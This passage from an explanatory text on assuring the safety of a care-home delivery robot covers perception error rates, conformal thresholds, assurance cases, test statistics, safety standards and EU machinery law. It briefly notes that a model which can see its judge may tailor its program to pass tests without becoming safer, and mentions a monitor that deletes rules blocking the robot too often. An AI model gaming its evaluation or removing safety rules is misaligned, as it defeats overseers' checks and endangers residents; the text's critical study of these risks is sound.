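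The calculation assumes that the test images are, and will remain, a fair sample of what the camera sees. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much this assumption matters in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that a plane would deviate too far from the centre line, given that it very probably starts on the line and pointing straight.

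| Light during the two halves of the run | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure on a bright day and little more than half the true figure in the dark. The soup robot's miss rate of 2% could mislead in the same way. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people by day and 11% at night, and 18 of the 20 daily entries take place by day. The average is 2%, but the two night entries account for more than half of the wrong entries. If four of the daytime entries fall after dark in winter, the same detector's average miss rate rises to 4%, and the robot enters an occupied corridor every 12 or 13 days.

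The TaxiNet model also treats each error as independent of the last, making a new random choice at every step. If the robot needed two clear looks before entering, independent misses would lead to a wrong entry only about once in 1,250 days. If all misses had lasting causes, such as the laundry trolley, the robot would still enter wrongly once every 25 days. The engineer therefore has to measure errors over whole sequences of images and include their causes in the model.

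Peper and colleagues offer a way to weaken the guarantee gradually when the surroundings change. They replace each error rate with a range, so the miss rate might lie between 1% and 3%, and the model checker uses the worst value in the range. For the soup robot, that worst value would mean a wrong entry every 17 days. When the robot moves to another building, somebody collects new data there, and the method calculates the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. The result might be 80% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 99%. In tests on a synthetic task and a simulated car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. However, the home has to collect labelled data in the new building before it learns that the old guarantee no longer applies.

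### Conformal prediction for a detector

Conformal prediction, which ConformalNL2LTL uses for translation, can set a detector's threshold without a model of the detector's errors. Suppose the detector gives each image a higher score the more likely it seems that a person is present. The engineer collects 199 images of the corridor with somebody in it and sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest score. The robot treats any image that scores at or above this threshold as showing a person.

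The ranking argument used for translation also applies here. If the next image of an occupied corridor comes from the same source, the chance that it scores below the threshold is 4 in 200, or 2%, regardless of the detector's design or size. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV, a competing verifier, includes a conformal method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

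A lower miss rate requires more data. To guarantee at most one miss in 7,300, the engineer needs at least 7,299 images and has to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so the threshold will probably be so low that the robot also waits for objects such as coat stands.

The 2% is also an average over everybody in the corridor. If a tenth of them use wheelchairs, the detector could miss wheelchair users 20% of the time and never miss anyone else, and the guarantee would still hold. The engineer can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, if there are enough images of each.

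The guarantee fails if the home's lighting or the camera's position changes. It also fails if the 199 images come from a few short videos, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### When there is no plan to check

A vision-language-action model produces no plan that a checker could compare with a formula. Measured error rates are also harder to use, because the model outputs nothing between the image and the movement. Păsăreanu and colleagues could measure TaxiNet's errors because it outputs a position, which the controller then acts on.

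A direct proof about the network is not yet feasible. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about seven billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the small vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could verify only some of the time. Even if it were feasible, the engineer would have to define which movements are wrong for which images.

What remains possible is to limit the movements themselves. The engineer places a conventional controller between the network and the motors, and this controller changes or blocks any command that exceeds a limit. Suppose the arm may not reach beyond the edge of the kitchen counter. The controller caps the speed of its tip at 0.25 metres per second, a stop command takes 0.1 seconds to act, and the arm then needs 2 centimetres to stop. If the controller stops the arm whenever its tip comes within

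0.25 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.045 metres

of the edge, the tip never crosses it. This proof covers every output the network could produce. It relies on sensors in the joints, which measure the arm's position directly, so it doesn't need the camera or the detection assumption. It does need working brakes and an accurate figure for the delay.

A force limit, which stops the arm when a sensor in the wrist detects that it is pushing too hard, makes contact less harmful but can't prevent it. A limit on space protects people only while they stay outside the arm's area. If a resident reaches across the counter, safety again depends on detecting people, which a light curtain (a row of beams that a hand interrupts) could do without a learned model.

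Many dangerous movements stay within all these limits. The arm could slowly tip hot soup into somebody's lap while staying well below any limit on speed or force. The controller could prevent this by always keeping the bowl level, but then the robot could never pour. No limit on movement would stop the arm from handing soup to a resident who cannot swallow it, because that danger depends on who she is.

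The most effective limit for the soup robot is on where its arm may work. If b means that the arm's brakes are on, the rule G(¬k → b) locks the arm everywhere outside the kitchen. The learned model can still drop the bowl on the kitchen floor, but it can't swing the arm into anyone in the corridor or room 4.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Every method in this section needs some description of the physical world, whether an error bound, a table of rates or a braking distance. Researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee such descriptions can support, a question that also arises well outside robotics.

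David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for strong guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that developers of advanced AI combine a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, and others can audit the result. Tests can't provide such a guarantee because they leave out situations nobody thought of, which matter more as systems become more capable.

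The world model can leave possibilities open, but the proof then has to cover all of them. To calculate a safe distance in the corridor, an engineer needs only an upper limit on how fast a resident will move, say 2 metres per second, and doesn't need to know where she will walk. That assumption may be wrong, but it is written down, so somebody can test it.

Andrew Dickson argued the opposite in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and nobody has a complete and exact description of the physical world to connect them with. Predicting what a machine will do around people would require far better models, and far more detailed measurements of the starting conditions, than anybody can obtain. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He also points out that a user can check a proof about a program on any computer,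 but no proof can show that a particular robot's brakes are in the condition the proof assumes, so somebody has to keep inspecting them.

People who work on verification acknowledge much of the difficulty. Watson and colleagues write that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when their surroundings disturb them. Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, had already in 2016 named modelling the environment as a central challenge for verified AI.

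The two sides disagree most about whether a world model can be broad enough to be true yet still narrow enough to be useful. If residents in the model can do anything at any moment, the verifier will reject every robot that moves, because someone could always fall in front of it. A model limited to what residents usually do allows a proof to succeed, but the proof doesn't cover a resident falling. Dalrymple and colleagues propose assigning probabilities to such events, but those probabilities have to come from data, and the TaxiNet results show how far off an estimate can be when the light changes.

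In 2025 Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the approach against its critics. Part of the answer is that a guarantee requires only a model adequate for a particular use, not a model of the whole world. The limits on the robot's arm are an example, because the relevant facts are few and an engineer can measure each one. Peper and colleagues' method addresses another part of the criticism, since it calculates how far to trust a model in a new place instead of assuming the model is right.

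Progress in AI has weakened the objection that proofs cost too much. Claude has written large software proofs, and a two-person team used Anthropic's coding agent to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. This progress doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the facts that go into a proof. A model can't learn how often residents of this home fall by searching for a proof. Dantas and colleagues found no approach for language-model agents that is at once sound, complete, scalable, tied to the real meaning of its terms and useful to the people it serves.

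Engineers can also change the environment so that a simple model fits it. The damper on Jackson and Zave's turnstile does this, as do the fences along railway tracks. The care home could fit doors that lock while the robot is in the corridor, with sensors that confirm nobody is inside before it enters. The proof would then depend on locks and sensors, which are much easier to test than a person detector. The locks would reduce the risk of a collision, but they would also keep residents out of a corridor they need to use and could block staff in an emergency.

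## Judging a whole safety claim

A manufacturer offers the care home a robot and says the robot's instructions are formally verified. The home asks an assessor whether this makes the robot safe enough to use. The assessor can conclude very little from this statement alone, because the manufacturer could truthfully make it after proving only that the robot never enters the medicine store.

### Six questions for the manufacturer

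The assessor can ask these questions in order:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which requirements did the check cover? | The hazard analysis, with a formula for each hazard or a reason why it has none |
| Who confirmed that the formulas express what people meant? | Example traces, with the verdicts of the staff who judged them |
| Which environment model did the checker use? | The model, a list of its assumptions, and measurements that support them |
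| How often are the sensors wrong? | Error rates from this building, broken down by lighting and by group of residents |
| Which software version did the engineers check? | Fingerprints of the files they checked and of the files on the robot |
| What happens when the robot violates a rule? | Records of staged violations, including stopping distances |

A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anybody alters the file.

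The order matters because a bad answer to one question can make the later questions irrelevant. For example, if no requirement covers hot soup, an excellent person detector will not prevent a burn.

Software versions need particular care when the robot reaches its language model over the internet, because the supplier can replace the model without anyone touching the robot. If the model only writes plans and a checker tests every plan, a new version's plans may fail more often, but the guarantee stays the same. If the model also writes formulas or hazard reports, the old error rates no longer apply, and someone has to measure the new version's.

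### An assurance case for the soup robot

An assurance case combines the answers into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Britain has required such cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, under the name "safety cases". For the soup robot, an outline might look like this, with invented figures:

```
CLAIM     No delivery breaks a rule about the corridor,
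          whether the home's or the nurse's.
ARGUMENT  If statements 1 to 6 are true, so is the claim.    PROVED

1  The plan satisfies every formula in the
   environment model.                                        PROVED
     Evidence: the model checker's result for this plan
2  The formulas express what the home and the nurse meant.   MEASURED
     Evidence: staff verdicts, 1 wrong formula in 1,000
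3  The detector reports anyone who is in the corridor.       MEASURED
     Evidence: trials in this corridor, 2% of people missed
4  The robot starts and stops as the model describes.        MEASURED
     Evidence: timed runs with a full bowl, 1 fault in 10,000
5  Nobody steps in between the last look and the move.       ASSUMED
     Evidence: none, but the gap is a tenth of a second
6  The robot runs the software that the engineers checked.   MEASURED
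     Evidence: fingerprints compared at every start
```

The outline shows that the claim is too strong. Statement 3 is false on 2% of the occasions when somebody is in the corridor, so the manufacturer can't truthfully claim that no delivery breaks a rule. It can claim at most that deliveries rarely break a rule, and it then has to work out how often they do.

An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An assessor should therefore look for situations that would make each statement false. Statement 4, for example, would be false if a resident leaned on the waiting robot and pushed it through the door.

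### What a test without failures shows

Manufacturers often support a measured statement with a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

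*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a perfect test would happen less than 5% of the time.

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands in its benchmark, so the upper bound on its error rate for unsafe commands is about 3%. If staff gave the robot one unsafe command a week, a gate with that error rate would accept one about every eight months. The bound applies only to commands like those in the benchmark, which SafeGate's developers wrote.

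Now suppose the home wants no more than one wrong entry in a million deliveries. Showing this by testing takes about three million deliveries without a wrong entry, or 410 years at 20 deliveries a day. A single wrong entry would raise the number to about 4.7 million. A manufacturer with 1,000 robots in use could collect three million deliveries in 150 days, but the result would apply to this home only if its corridor resembled the others and no update had changed the software during that time.

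A person or program also has to decide whether each trial was a failure. If this judge detects only three out of four failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4/*n*. Li and colleagues list five quantities that current reports on robot programs rarely state: judge error, the cost of the evaluation, the variance of the results, how well simulation matches reality, and whether the model that wrote the program could see the judge. A model that can see the judge may adapt its program to pass the test without making it any safer.

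### Adding up the risks

The assurance case also shows how to combine separate error rates. Its argument proves that the claim holds whenever all six statements are true, so a delivery can break a rule only if at least one statement is false. Take three ways in which that can happen: the translation is wrong (*T*), the detector misses somebody (*S*), or the robot does not move as the model describes (*E*). Then

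P(*T* or *S* or *E*) ≤ P(*T*) + P(*S*) + P(*E*)

The sum can't be too low, whether or not the failures are independent, because it counts every delivery with a failure at least once. It is too high if two things go wrong in the same delivery, because it counts that delivery twice.

For the soup robot, somebody is in the corridor on 10% of deliveries and the detector misses 2% of these people, so P(*S*) is 0.002 per delivery. With the figures from the outline, the sum is

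0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0031

At 20 deliveries a day, that is at most one failure every 16 days on average. Even if failures always occurred together, the probability would be at least 0.002, so assuming independence would gain very little.

A better detector would help most and could remove nearly two-thirds of the total, while better brakes would make almost no difference. If nobody confirms the formulas, even the best rate in the translation experiments described earlier, 97.2%, would leave 0.028 for translation, which is nine times the whole sum above. Some wrong formulas would be harmless, but without evidence about how many, the assessor has to count them all.

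For the robot to fail no more than once in a million deliveries, its detector could miss at most one person in 100,000, even if translation and movement were perfect. The detector's present miss rate is 2,000 times that limit.

Multiplying probabilities does assume independence. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second camera that also misses 2% of people, and claims that both will miss the same person only 0.04% of the time. The misses are not independent if the same laundry trolley blocks both cameras. Without further evidence, the assessor can only conclude that both cameras will miss the same person at most 2% of the time.

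If three upper bounds from tests each have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low may be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in their total, each bound needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.1/*n*.

Finally, the sum includes only the failures on the list. It leaves out statement 5, for which the home has no figure, and any hazard that nobody thought of.

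### Performance levels

Functional safety standards set targets for safety functions, which are actions a control system takes to reduce a risk, such as stopping the robot when somebody is close. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems, including their software. It defines four safety integrity levels and covers a system from hazard analysis to removal from service. It also requires an assessment by people with some independence from the developers, and it recommends formal methods more strongly at the higher levels.

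ISO 13849, the corresponding standard for machinery, uses five performance levels:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The designer chooses a level based on how badly the hazard could injure somebody, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they can avoid it. A broken hip is a serious injury and residents use the corridor all day, so the method in ISO 13849 would give level d if they can usually step aside and level e if they can't.

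One wrong entry in 25 days is about 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour, or 17 times the upper limit for level a. This comparison is rough because the rates in the table mainly cover random hardware failures, such as a broken relay. A detector that misses somebody in poor light may be working as its developers built it. The standards deal with such built-in faults mainly through rules for developing and testing the system. A manufacturer could therefore correctly claim level d for the electronics even if the robot's detector misses one person in fifty, so the assessor should ask which parts the level covers.

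Huang and colleagues describe their two redundant computers as a practical path toward level d and Category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. If one computer fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. This is useful against hardware faults, but it would not help the resident behind the laundry trolley if both computers ran the same detector on similar images.

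### Keeping the language model outside the safety function

Guidance on AI in safety functions is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment while a safety function without AI protects people from it, and to help engineers develop a safety function. It is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but no requirements they could claim to meet.

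Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for the same three arrangements, for use with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. DIN's entry still described Part 1 as a project in 2026, so an assessor should check Part 1's status before accepting a claim of compliance.

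Most engineers choose the second arrangement and keep the language model outside the safety function. The soup robot could carry a laser scanner certified for detecting people, with a simple circuit that stops the wheels when anything comes too close. The language model could then write any plan without affecting the scanner. The assessor would need evidence about the scanner, the circuit and the brakes, but not about the language model. The standards have established methods for assessing those three parts.

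In the system by Huang and colleagues, which is an example of the third arrangement, a language model interprets the standard at the design stage. However, the system detects people with a neural network, because Huang and colleagues consider traditional sensors "semantically blind". A laser scanner can't distinguish a resident from a coat stand, so a robot that relies on one will often stop unnecessarily.

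The larger problem is that some hazards have no simple safety function. A scanner can't detect that the resident in room 4 is unable to swallow thin soup, or that a power strip lies under the bowl. Protection against these hazards depends on the instruction screening described earlier, so a language model that does the screening is performing a safety function.

### European law in December 2026

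If the home is in the European Union, some learned parts will need approval from an outside body. The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the two laws never apply in parallel, so a robot has to meet whichever one applies on the day it goes on the market.

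The regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that contain such systems, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it, as the soup robot's detector did. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial source, says it does. This interpretation has no legal force, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks having to arrange an assessment late.

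The regulation also requires evidence that the assessor can use. The robot must be able to identify its safety-related software at any time, and must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The manufacturer has to keep both records only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the home should secure its own access to them in the purchase contract.

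Two further rules affect how engineers can use language models. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour may not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is easy to check for a robot with a fixed set of skills, but a robot that accepts any instruction has no obvious defined task. Machines also may not change their own settings or rules if this could create a hazard. A monitor like LogicGuard, which deletes rules that block the robot too often, would therefore have to keep the corridor clause.

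The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, no longer applies its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among others, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

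Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls this period a two-year limbo, because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full, but agrees that much depends on what the Commission writes. Products that remain directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules also have until 2 August 2028, but machinery manufacturers still lack the text of the requirements they will have to meet.

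Under the amended AI Act, a language model counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people. The European Commission gives detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function, which seems to include both the person detector and a language model that screens instructions. A model that only plans deliveries has a different purpose, but it could still qualify if a bad plan could hurt somebody. Keeping the model outside the safety function therefore helps legally only if the scanner and other protections stop a bad plan from hurting anyone.

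### How strong the published evidence is

A manufacturer may cite published research in place of its own measurements. Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a method from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence, to assess the published evidence for nine principal claims about checking language-model agents. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", two were "Moderate", and none were "High".

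Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of these weaknesses: limitations in the studies' methods, conflicting results, test settings too different from real use, and too few studies or tasks. The seven lowest-rated claims had every weakness except conflicting results. For instance, the claim about the drawbacks of blocking rests on one study, which tested only shop and airline transactions and reported no confidence intervals, and the claim that runtime monitors achieve full compliance in closed domains rests on two.

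A "Very Low" rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, not that the claim is false. The two claims rated "Moderate" are also of limited help to a manufacturer. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that language models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time, but correct syntax is no evidence that the formulas have the right meaning.

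The ratings have weaknesses. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", and under that rule the two "Moderate" claims would drop to "Very Low", like the other seven. A single reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers missing. More papers could change some ratings, but no claim in the review had support from an independent replication at several sites.

A published translation accuracy or detection rate therefore can't serve as the evidence for statement 2 or 3 of the soup robot's assurance case. Dantas and colleagues recommend treating a specification like any other engineering product, with version control, tests and review by other people. They also recommend measuring how often a system completes its tasks both correctly and safely, not just how many forbidden actions it blocks.
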